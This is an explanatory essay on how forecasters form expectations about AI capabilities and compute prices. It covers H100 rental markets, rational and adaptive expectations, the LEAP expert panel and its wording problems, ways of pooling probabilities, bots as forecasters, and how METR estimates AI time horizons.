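# How forecasters form expectations about AI progress and compute prices

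## What forecasting means when there is no market price to read

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) try to predict how capable AI systems will become, how much harm they may do, what their computing power will cost and how much companies will invest in it. Economists developed their theory of expectations mostly for farm goods and securities, which have public prices and repeated outcomes. By contrast, few AI forecasts have come due, and the people with the best data often keep it private. Even computing power, which companies buy and sell all the time, has no single public price.

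### One chip, one year ahead

Suppose that in October 2026 a company renting Nvidia's H100, a chip used to train and run AI models, must budget for the hourly rent it will pay in October 2027. It knows its own contract and can ask suppliers for quotes or look at published measures. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave two such measures for mid-October. An index of completed rentals from neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, stood at $2.74 an hour. The median advertised rate, from 36 listings, was $3.53. The article named neither index and warned against comparing them directly, since they cover different data over different days. Still, a company that doesn't know whether the going rate is nearer $2.74 or $3.53 is unsure of today's rent as well as next year's.

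The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives, described the compute market in its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026). Its preliminary understanding is that prices form mainly in opaque two-party deals and differ dramatically by provider, region and contract structure, and that private agreements carry most of the economic value. So the company cannot see what its rivals pay or how much of its suppliers' capacity is idle.

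Partial price information sometimes becomes public. In November 2026 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that customers renewing multiyear rentals of Hopper chips (the H100's generation) had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). That figure is only the top of the range, and Nvidia has an interest in showing that its old chips hold their value. The remark also came a month too late to inform the October budget.

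That last point matters for judging the budget afterwards. Economists call everything a forecaster knows at the time of the forecast the *information set*. In October, the company's information set included neither Kress's remark nor a US export rule announced in November, which left Asian data centres with capacity they had meant to rent to Chinese customers. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reported that the rent for Nvidia's newer B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19. Rents had already been slipping during October, so the rule may not explain the whole fall. A forecaster in early October could still have given such a rule some probability.

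### What a price can carry

The company's problem would be smaller in an open market with many traders, because the price would already reflect much of what other people know. Hayek (1945) illustrates this with tin in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. If someone finds a new use for tin, or a source of supply disappears, the *equilibrium price* (at which buyers want as much as sellers offer) goes up. Users of tin then use less of it, and they don't need to know which of the two events happened. A few people who do know shift supplies towards the new need, others fill the gap they leave, and the effect spreads to substitutes for tin and to goods made from it.

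Hayek added that prices convey information about scarcity less well as they become more rigid, although other contract terms may adjust instead. Chip rents are quite rigid. A rent fixed for several years doesn't reflect changes in scarcity until the contract ends, and then it adjusts to all of them at once. The doubling of Hopper rents looks like an example of this.

Even a flexible public price leaves something out. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, modelled an asset whose return has two parts:

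return = θ + ε

A trader can pay a cost c to learn θ, but nobody can learn ε in advance. Traders who have paid buy more when θ is high, which pushes the price up. The others see the price and learn from long experience how it relates to the return. They cannot infer θ from it exactly, because the asset's supply also varies and they do not observe it. A high price may mean that informed traders have good news, or only that supply is low.

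Suppose supply did not vary. Everyone could then infer θ from the price for free, so nobody would pay c. But if nobody paid, the price would contain no information, and any one trader could gain by paying. The market therefore has no equilibrium. For one to exist, traders must be unable to infer everything from the price, so that those who pay c can recover it. Grossman and Stiglitz proved this for a particular case, with normally distributed quantities and a fixed aversion to risk, and offered the general claims as conjectures. In their case, cheaper information makes the price more informative. Extra noise leaves it just as informative, because more traders then find it worth paying.

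The buyer of H100 hours is worse off than the uninformed traders in that model, who all see one price. Public prices for future rents are only starting to appear. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) reports that CME Group's futures were still awaiting US approval, and Compute Desk (2026) announced a first listing on an EU-regulated venue in December. A thin market may not help much. The prediction market Kalshi already lists contracts on compute prices, but the research firm Allium found that two days before a contract closed, its price was typically about 10% away from the final value (Fortune, 2026).

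### The rational benchmark

Without a price to compare against, a forecaster needs another standard for what a good forecast would have been. Economists usually take it from Muth (1961), in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*. His hypothesis was that firms' expectations, for a given information set, are distributed around the prediction of the relevant economic theory. The strict version is *full-information rational expectations*, in which every forecaster has all available information and uses it correctly:

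forecast = E[outcome | information set]

The right-hand side is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given what people know at the time. Forecast errors (the outcome minus the forecast) therefore average zero over many forecasts and are uncorrelated with anything people knew when they made the forecasts. The second condition is harder to meet. Suppose a firm's H100 forecasts came out too low whenever suppliers had reported long waiting lists on the day of the forecast. The firm was failing to use that information and could have done better by raising its forecasts on those days, even if its errors on other days brought the average back to zero.

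Muth argued that if theory predicted prices much better than firms did, somebody could profit from the difference by speculating or selling forecasts, and would keep doing so until the difference disappeared. He did not claim that forecasters are always right, that they agree, or that they solve equations.

His market model shows why expectations and outcomes have to fit each other. Producers choose this period's output from the price they expect, and the good cannot be stored. Measure every price as a distance from equilibrium. Buyers want less as the price rises, by β units per dollar, and producers make γ units more for each dollar they expect. Setting the two amounts equal gives

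average price = −(γ/β) × expected price

In Muth's model, γ/β is the response of supply to the expected price divided by the response of demand to the actual price. If this ratio is 0.5 and all producers expect a price $1 above equilibrium, they produce too much, and the price averages $0.50 below equilibrium. Only a forecast of the equilibrium price is correct on average, so that is the rational forecast. Chip rental partly resembles this model, because suppliers order capacity ahead of demand and nobody can save an unused hour for later. But a data centre lasts for years, whereas Muth's producers start afresh each period.

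Muth also addressed the finding that reported expectations usually understate how much things change, which seems to count against him. Good forecasts should understate changes, because an outcome equals the forecast plus an error, and if the error is unrelated to the forecast, outcomes must vary more than forecasts. If forecasters can foresee 60% of the variance in rents, their forecasts will move on average only 60 cents for each dollar that rents move. Understating changes is therefore weak evidence of bad forecasting, and repeatedly missing in the same direction is much stronger evidence.

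DeCanio (1979), in *Rational Expectations and Learning from Experience*, complained that the literature was strangely vague about how people come to forecast this well, and argued that whether competition weeds out poor forecasters depends on how costly and difficult it is to forecast well. Thomas Sargent, one of the theory's pioneers, gives a partial answer in his article for Econlib, an online economics library. He says that people who must forecast the same price repeatedly adjust their rules until the avoidable errors are gone. This learning depends on repetition, and the H100 has been on the market for only about four years, long enough for about four one-year forecasts that do not overlap.

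Owners normally expect a chip to lose value as it ages, yet H100 rents rose 35% between January and late October 2026, according to data from the firm Ornn, published by the investor Andreessen Horowitz and reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Anyone who projected a fall in January was badly wrong, but one miss in so short a record isn't enough to show whether they ignored available evidence or had bad luck.

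### How real forecasts depart from it

The oldest alternatives are mechanical rules that use nothing except past prices. Under *adaptive expectations* the forecaster corrects the last forecast by a fixed share, k, of the last error:

next forecast = last forecast + k × (actual price − last forecast)

Let k be 0.5, let the first forecast be $2.00, and let the rent climb by $0.40 each period. (The figures are invented.)

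| Period | Forecast | Actual rent | Error | Next forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 | $2.40 | $0.40 | $2.20 |
| 2 | $2.20 | $2.80 | $0.60 | $2.50 |
| 3 | $2.50 | $3.20 | $0.70 | $2.85 |

The forecaster raises the forecast each time but still falls further behind. If the climb goes on, the error settles near $0.80, and the forecast is always too low, which the rational benchmark rules out. But the rule amounts to a weighted average of past prices, with weights that shrink by a constant factor as the prices get older, and Muth showed that such an average is the best available forecast when the shocks are a mixture of lasting and temporary ones. The right k depends partly on that mixture. It should be small when rents jump because of a week's outage and large when they jump because demand has permanently risen.

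*Extrapolative expectations* carry the latest change forward:

next forecast = latest price + g × (latest price − price before that)

With g equal to 1, this rule predicts the $3.20 of period 3 exactly and then predicts $3.60 for period 4. If the rent instead drops to $3.00, extrapolation misses by $0.60, while the adaptive forecast of $2.85 misses by only $0.15. Which rule is more accurate depends on whether the trend holds.

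Other departures come from what people know. Under *sticky-information expectations* only some forecasters update in any period, perhaps because updating takes time and money, and the rest repeat their old number. If a share s updates, then for a fixed target date

average forecast = s × up-to-date forecast + (1 − s) × last period's average

If news lifts the well-informed forecast from $2.50 to $3.00 and a quarter of forecasters update each period, the average forecast rises to about $2.63, then to about $2.72, and continues toward $3.00 in smaller steps. Muth described a similar but simpler case, in which some firms receive market information a period later than others. As a group, the firms then behave as if they gave too little weight to the latest news.

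Under *noisy-information expectations* everybody updates, but each sees only a blurred signal, such as one supplier's quote. A sensible forecaster moves part of the way towards it:

new forecast = old forecast + K × (signal − old forecast)

K lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller when the signal is less reliable. If a company expected $2.50, hears a quote of $3.00, and trusts the quote about as much as its own estimate, it moves its forecast to $2.75. In both the sticky and the noisy case, the average forecast reacts too slowly, and an outsider with all the data could predict its errors. Each forecaster may still have reasoned correctly from the information they had, so a slow-moving average is evidence against *full information* but doesn't show that any single forecaster is irrational.

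*Overreaction to recent news* is the opposite fault:

forecast = rational forecast + m × latest news, with m above zero

If an announcement justifies raising the forecast by $0.20 and m is 0.5, the forecaster adds half of that $0.20 again, raising the forecast by $0.30, and will on average have to lower it by $0.10 later. Muth allowed for this too, by multiplying the weight on the latest shock by a factor that could be above or below 1. In his model, the bias did no harm when shocks were independent, because the latest shock did not help predict the next, but it mattered a great deal when shocks were permanent. He left open whether such biases were important in practice.

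### Points, probabilities and distributions

The company needs a single number for its budget, say $2.60 an hour. This *point forecast* is ambiguous until the forecaster says whether it is the average of the possible outcomes or the median, the value that the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. The two differ when one tail of the distribution is longer, as may well be the case for a rent that can double but cannot fall below zero.

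A *probability* forecast gives the chance of an event that can be clearly checked, such as a 30% chance that the rent on a named index exceeds $3.00 on a named day. A *distribution* covers every possible outcome and is often summarized by a few points, such as a 10% chance of a rent below $1.80, a median of $2.60, and a 10% chance of a rent above $4.10. A point forecast and the probability of crossing any threshold can be calculated from a full distribution, but a point forecast or a single probability isn't enough to recover the distribution. Company guidance tends to fall between a point forecast and a full distribution. Nvidia told investors to expect about $130 billion of revenue in its next quarter, give or take 3%, as Observer reported. That is a range of roughly $126 billion to $134 billion, and without a stated probability for it, an outsider cannot tell how surprising $135 billion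 would be.

### What is missing for each quantity

For capabilities, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe three problems for forecasters in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. (Language models drafted most of this RAND study, and the researchers directed, checked and revised the text.) Too few forecasts can yet be checked against outcomes to show whose probabilities deserve trust. Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to score models, often saturate within two years of release, with the best models scoring too near the top for the test to distinguish them. Outsiders also cannot continuously track what the newest models can do. The study identifies AI speeding up AI research as the most relevant early sign of rapid gains, and the laboratories are best placed to measure that speed-up.

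Forecasters of risks may have no outcomes to work from. Nobody can count the past frequency of a catastrophe that has never happened, and a count of smaller incidents includes only those that somebody noticed and disclosed. A warning that leads people to take precautions may also prevent the event that would have shown it to be right.

Compute prices are set every day, but many are hard to obtain. In December 2026, S&P Global Energy began publishing daily Platts assessments of H100 rental prices, but these cover only on-demand and interruptible service. According to the CFTC, most of the value lies in private agreements. Compute Desk says it builds its indexes from verified private deals for reserved capacity, which would fill part of the gap if its sample is representative. Neither source can provide the long price history that wheat and oil forecasters start from.

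*Investment* is the best documented of the four, because listed companies publish their spending and revenue every quarter. But the totals come late and reveal little about details such as the terms of supply contracts or how much of the installed capacity customers use. According to Observer, some of Nvidia's customers need its financial backing to buy its equipment, and revenue alone does not show how many of those orders would remain if the backing stopped.

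## How survey and panel forecasters reach a number

Many of the best-known forecasts about AI are medians of survey answers. Somebody writes a question and chooses background data for it, each respondent answers, and the organisers combine the answers into one number. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025, is a good example of this process because the institute publishes the question wording, the background data and many of the respondents' written reasons.

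### From question to answer

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The median expert answers were 10%, 20% and 60%. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 as the most important and difficult in mathematics, and by July 2025 mathematicians had solved one.

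Respondents interpreted the wording differently, so two people with the same view of AI could give different answers. Those with high forecasts tended to count any real speedup of human research as substantial assistance, while those with low forecasts wanted more. The resolution criteria were fairly strict, requiring a contribution that people probably could not have made without AI.

LEAP also shows respondents a recent value of the quantity where one exists. For a question about the share of US working hours in which people use generative AI, the panel saw a value of 2%, from an early version of an economics paper. A later version implied a better estimate of about 4.1%. The median expert forecast 18% for 2030, which is nine times the 2% shown but only a little over four times the later estimate. Seeing 4.1% would presumably have raised the forecasts of respondents who multiplied the starting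 value by a growth rate, but it would not have raised the forecasts of those who simply pictured the workplace of 2030.

Next, a respondent needs a starting point, such as a *reference class* (a set of similar past cases). One solved problem in 25 years is a rate of about 4% a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one more solution is about 20% by the end of 2030 and 47% by the end of 2040. The median expert gave the same number for 2030 and a higher one for 2040, even though the question counts only solutions in which AI plays a large part. Many forecasters who gave low probabilities cited this record. Those who gave high probabilities mostly ignored it or argued that AI changes the odds. They pointed instead to trends such as AI's gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and its scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems. The best score on FrontierMath's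 easier tiers rose from about 1% in June 2024 to 29% in August 2025.

Respondents then adjust for whatever else they know. Those with high forecasts most often cited a January 2025 remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Those with low forecasts generally left it out or dismissed it as corporate talk. Adjustments can make a forecast worse. In a survey about AI progress in 2025, many respondents expected laboratories to avoid reporting high scores on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, because such scores would attract scrutiny. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* lists this expectation among the reasons their forecasts were too low.

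### Combining the answers

Suppose five forecasters give an event probabilities of 1%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 80%. (The figures are invented.) The median is 10% and the mean is 25.2%. A third rule, the *geometric mean of odds*, first turns each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), which gives 0.010, 0.053, 0.111, 0.429 and 4. Then

pooled odds = (product of the five odds)^(1/5) = 0.159

and turning these odds back into a probability gives 0.159/1.159, or 13.7%. The three rules also respond differently when one person changes an extreme answer:

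| Rule | Original answers | If the 1% becomes 0.01% | If the 80% becomes 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Mean | 25.2% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 13.7% | 5.9% | 23.2% |

If a forecaster who is already below the median lowers their answer from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the median stays the same and the mean barely changes, but the geometric mean of odds can fall by more than half. That sensitivity is useful if the forecaster has good grounds for such a low number and harmful if they typed it carelessly. A single answer of 0% would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other forecasters said.

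LEAP mostly reports medians, and Murphy and colleagues note that a simple median does quite well in many settings. For questions that divide 100% among several outcomes, LEAP uses means, because the medians might not add up to 100%.

On most questions about quantities, each LEAP respondent gives a 25th, a 50th and a 75th percentile. The institute takes the median of each separately, so "the median expert" in its results is a composite of many people's answers. For AI-assisted working hours in 2030, these medians were 9%, 18% and 28%. They give an idea of how unsure individual experts were, but not of how much the experts disagreed with each other. When the institute pooled everyone's full distribution, the middle half ran from 7.3% to 34.6%. Across all such questions, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the total variation and each expert's own uncertainty for 49%.

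### Whom LEAP asks, and what they write

In its first three surveys, LEAP received answers from 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. It also asked 60 *superforecasters*, people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the US public. The Forecasting Research Institute planned roughly one survey a month for at least three years. It ran the ninth in May and June 2026, according to its report *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

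Each survey has five or six questions. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90. Experts receive about $167 per survey, superforecasters $83 and members of the public $8. The institute also pays prizes for accuracy, measured with *proper scoring rules*, which give forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe.

Respondents explain each forecast in writing, and the experts' explanations average 92 words. People and language models grade these explanations, and the best ones win prizes. The institute keeps the grading criteria secret so that respondents can't tailor their explanations to them.

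The rationales are useful because people can give similar numbers for very different reasons. The fourth survey, in late 2025, asked about the value of technology companies and the construction of data centres. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes how some respondents attributed high valuations and rapid building to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise revenue without more staff. The two groups should react in opposite ways to a fall in share prices.

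High and low forecasters also rely on different kinds of evidence. Murphy and colleagues summarised the reasons for each question, including these:

| Question | High forecasters cite | Low forecasters cite |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath scores | Recent jumps; gains from giving models more computing time per problem | Progress flattening out; limits of current model designs |
| Driverless share of US ride-hailing | Waymo more than doubling each year | Years of overpromising; the need to adapt to each city |
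| US electricity used by AI | Announced spending plans; competition with China | Permits, cooling water and transmission lines |
| Private investment in AI | Adoption still at an early stage | Slow productivity gains; the dot-com bubble |
| Overall speed of AI progress | Steady gains from scale; AI speeding up AI research | Shortages of energy and good data; the need for a new kind of model |

Forecasters who give high numbers generally extend trends, while those who give low numbers point to obstacles. But forecasters also draw opposite conclusions from much the same evidence. One expert thought that progress since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 gave no reason to expect rapid progress over the next five years. Another thought progress over almost the same period had been immense and concluded that highly autonomous systems could follow.

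Some results would change the forecasts even of people who disagree this much. *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reports how likely experts and superforecasters thought a threefold acceleration in AI progress was. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' median probability would rise to 20.5% and the superforecasters' to 18%. Both groups agreed that better-than-human scores on day-long research tasks would give them little new information, because many of them already expected such scores by 2027.

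### Nine months of revisions

LEAP's eighth survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, repeated a question that respondents had first answered in summer 2025. It asks how AI's effect on society by 2040 will rank on the *technological Richter scale*, a roughly logarithmic scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity; level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture; and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Each respondent spreads 100% across the levels, which yields an average level for that person. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the group averages for people who answered both times:

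| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their old forecast, 15% raised it by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one. The superforecasters' most common first choice changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century", and the gap between them and the experts fell from 0.36 to 0.17.

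The institute's summary of the survey gives the size of these revisions, but the reasons are left to the individual rationales. The explanations from 2025 suggest possible reasons. Respondents who chose high levels cited the speed of deployment and AI improving AI, while those who chose low levels doubted that recent growth could last. Nine more months of fast growth would support the first group's view and give the second group some reason to reconsider, especially since AI had already beaten the panel's median forecast on a hard coding benchmark.

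Expectations can go out of date while a survey is still open. LEAP asked how long a software task the best AI model would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. METR measures this *time horizon* by how long the task takes a skilled person. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May METR added Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours, which was already most of the increase the median expert expected over eight months. Only people who answered in the last three days could have known this, so the published median combines forecasts made before and after the result was available.

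### How wording changes the answer

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers when machines will outperform people at every task and when they will be able to do every occupation. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, points out that the median date for occupations was 69 years later. The discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030* cites 2116 as the median expert's date for automating all human jobs, which would put the date for tasks at 2047. If machines can do every task better than people, it is hard to see which occupation they could not do. One of LEAP's authors answered that people can reasonably dispute whether the two questions are equivalent, but that does not seem enough to explain the whole 69-year gap.

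Surveys also differ in what they hold fixed. A *fixed-year* question asks how probable an event is within, say, 10, 20 or 50 years. A *fixed-probability* question asks in which year the probability will reach, say, 50%. A consistent forecaster would read both answers off the same curve, but a reader can easily confuse them. The eighth LEAP survey asked about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which it defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% probability that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 as the median year if that happens. This is not a 50% chance by 2050. Treating the medians as one person's answers gives

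0.80 × 0.50 = 40% by 2050

The same experts' upper quartile was 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.

Small probabilities are even more sensitive to the form of the question. In 2023, a Forecasting Research Institute survey asked people how likely human extinction was by 2100. Those who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. Those who answered in the form "1 in X", and were shown a few examples such as the chance of a lightning strike, gave a median of 1 in 15 million. It is natural to answer a percentage question in whole numbers, and the smallest whole percentage above zero is 1 in 100.

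LEAP's most disputed question described three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030, labeled slow, moderate and rapid. In the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard objected that this is already a great deal of progress, that respondents had no lower option, and that the label "slow" could pull their expectations upward. A LEAP author replied that the question asked which scenario matched *best*, so anyone who expected less could still choose "slow". The author added that other questions covered a wider range and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already arrived. The reply clarifies what choosing "slow" means, but it doesn't settle whether the descriptions influenced the answers. Testing that would require showing different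 versions to different people, and the author said that LEAP was including tests of framing.

A less obvious problem concerned what the numbers measured. The question asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%, and the institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed why the two differ. To adapt the example slightly, take someone who thinks rapid progress 23% likely, expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens, and expects 20% to choose it if it does not. Their average expected vote is

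0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

This is the best answer when the score depends on squared error, as it does in LEAP. If the score depended on absolute error, the best answer would be 20%. At least one superforecaster admitted answering the simpler question about the chance of rapid progress, and others may have done the same.

The institute corrected its report but defended asking about the panel's verdict, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so it needs a question it can score. Its researchers added that the report's main findings do not depend on this question. These points are fair, but the 23% still cannot serve as the experts' probability of rapid progress. titotal suggested asking for that probability directly and adding a separate question that can be scored.

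### Who answers, and whom they follow

People who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse. Of the 1,640 people LEAP found through AI companies, 57 took part, compared with 96 of the 881 it found through policy organisations. Employees of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of respondents to the first survey. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of respondents.

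Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by *raking*, which adjusts each respondent's weight until the sample matches the invited group on age, experience, affiliation and several other traits. The typical median did not change, and the largest change was about 0.4 standard deviations. Forecasts also differed little by profession. Of 408 comparisons between groups of experts, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, about as many as chance would produce. But weighting can only correct for traits the institute recorded. If the laboratory employees who know most about unreleased models are also the least willing to answer, giving their colleagues extra weight will not supply the missing knowledge.

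A large panel is accurate mainly because individual errors cancel, and they cancel less when people make the same mistakes. If n forecasters each have errors with standard deviation σ, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, then

variance of the average's error = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If 100 forecasters make independent errors with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, their average is typically off by 2 points. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.25, the average is typically off by about 10 points, which is no better than the average of four independent forecasters.

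*Herding*, in which forecasters move towards a published number, raises this correlation. It also makes a panel look more certain, because the answers bunch together even though nobody has learned anything about AI. LEAP respondents can compare their forecasts with other people's once the institute publishes the results. It published the first survey's results in November 2025, between the two rounds of the Richter-scale question. Superforecasters then moved towards the experts, which could be herding but could equally be both groups reacting to the same news. Errors can also be correlated without copying. Many forecasters who gave high numbers relied on the DeepMind remark about a Millennium problem, and they would all be wrong if that remark turned out to be unfounded.

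### Language models as forecasters

Language models can now carry out the same steps, from finding background data to combining several answers. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, describes a tournament for forecasting bots in autumn 2025. The five best bots with *scaffolding* (software that runs searches and organises the model's work) beat the same models without it by 5 to 11 points per question, on a scale that compares each entrant with its rivals. Models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so good scaffolding raised scores by about as much as nine months of model progress. Bots that used more research sources tended to score higher (correlation 0.42), although no single search provider gave a clear advantage. Averaging several forecasts and correcting them for past overconfidence or underconfidence also helped.

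LEAP's fifth survey included a question on whether such systems will overtake the best human forecasters. Good Judgment, the company that maintains the list of superforecasters, disputed the institute's account of their answers in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* and objected to the word "bullish". Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the matter and argues for combining superforecasters with AI.

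For forecasts of AI progress, the more relevant test is whether models can predict research results. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with questions about 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026, and scored each model only on advances that came after its training data ended. The best model, GPT-5.4, picked the right technical approach from four options 79% of the time. But when asked whether a described advance would happen by a given date, all six models scored close to 50%, below the 57% they would have scored by always answering "no".

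All six also dated advances too late, by an average of 4.9 to 35.9 months depending on the model. GPT-5.4, for example, predicted that a finding about opioid drugs would come out in November 2029, but it came out in December 2025. Some of this lateness may arise because the researchers asked for dates only for advances that had appeared by March 2026. If ten projects were each equally likely to succeed in any of the next ten years, a sensible forecast for each would be about five years. A researcher who checked after two years would find only the early successes, and every forecast for those would look too late. The near-chance results on whether an advance would happen at all are harder to explain this way. The forecasts improved when Wu and colleagues let the models search the web for material from before their training cutoff, but they still fell short of those made with unrestricted search.

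## Forecasting capabilities from trends and models

LEAP respondents who gave high numbers were often extending a trend, though seldom with a formula. Researchers who write the formula down have to make each choice explicit, so others can change one and see how far the forecast moves. Some researchers extend the trend in a single measure of capability, while others model what they think causes progress, such as spending on computing power, and forecast those causes.

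### Fitting a trend

Trend forecasters need a measure with a long history. Most benchmarks saturate too quickly to provide one, but METR's time horizon has a record going back to GPT-2 in 2019.

Forecasters then take the logarithm of task length, because a quantity that grows by a constant percentage forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Benchmark scores cannot exceed 100%, so forecasters usually convert a score p to its *log-odds*, ln(p/(1 − p)), extend the line on that scale and convert back. Suppose the best score on a hypothetical benchmark rises from 20% to 50% in a year. A straight line through the raw scores gives 80% next year and an impossible 110% the year after. In log-odds, the score rises from −1.39 to 0, and two more increases of that size give 80% and 94%.

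The forecaster also has to choose a window, meaning how far back the data should go. A long window averages out lucky and unlucky models, but if the pace has changed, it mixes the old pace with the new one. The fit itself is then routine:

log₂(horizon) = a + b × time

The doubling time is 1/b, and the forecast is the line's value at the target date. Its uncertainty comes from errors in the individual measurements, error in the slope, and possible changes in the trend. A forecaster can estimate the first two from the data, but not the third.

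Fitting a straight line on this scale means assuming exponential growth. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes new measurements, reports that an exponential curve fits models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing and tiny differences in the early data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

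### How METR estimates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. METR hires skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. If several people succeed at a task, its length is the geometric mean of their times. If nobody has succeeded, a researcher estimates the length. An AI model then attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

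METR fits a separate curve for each model:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Take h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, roughly the values for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The curve gives a 70% chance of success on a 3-hour task and a 30% chance on a 48-hour task. The 80% horizon follows from the same two numbers:

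80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β) = about 1.2 hours

The 80% figure is not independent evidence, because both horizons come from the same curve. One of the measure's main developers points out in a January note for METR (2026) that a model's 80% horizon can fall because the model got better at hard tasks.

METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It groups similar tasks into families and weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. To calculate error bars, METR repeatedly draws random samples of families, tasks and attempts and refits the curve each time.

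A model with a 50% horizon of two hours can succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long a model works on them. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

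### Running out of long tasks

METR can estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time only if it has plenty of tasks that the model fails, and it has few for the newest models. When METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the suite in January, the suite had 228 tasks, 31 of which took people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated how long the others would take. No task was longer than 30 hours.

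Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's central estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left METR without a firm upper bound.

With so little data at the long end, the shape of the curve matters more. In March METR (2026) tested how far reasonable changes in method would move the result:

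| Treatment of the Opus 4.6 data | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Adjust for noise in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Use only the private tasks | 7.2 hours |
| Use only private tasks and adjust for noise | 5.3 hours |

In the second row, strictly better performance lowers the horizon by three hours, which looks absurd. This happens because the curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there make the fit shallower. A shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, and there are no very long tasks to pull it back. Removing the short failures makes the curve steeper, which moves the crossing to a shorter task length.

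In March, METR also corrected a mistake in its software, which had been penalising steep curves. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Most of the alternatives METR tried lower the 50% horizon but leave it inside the published interval. METR considers the mix of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these choices.

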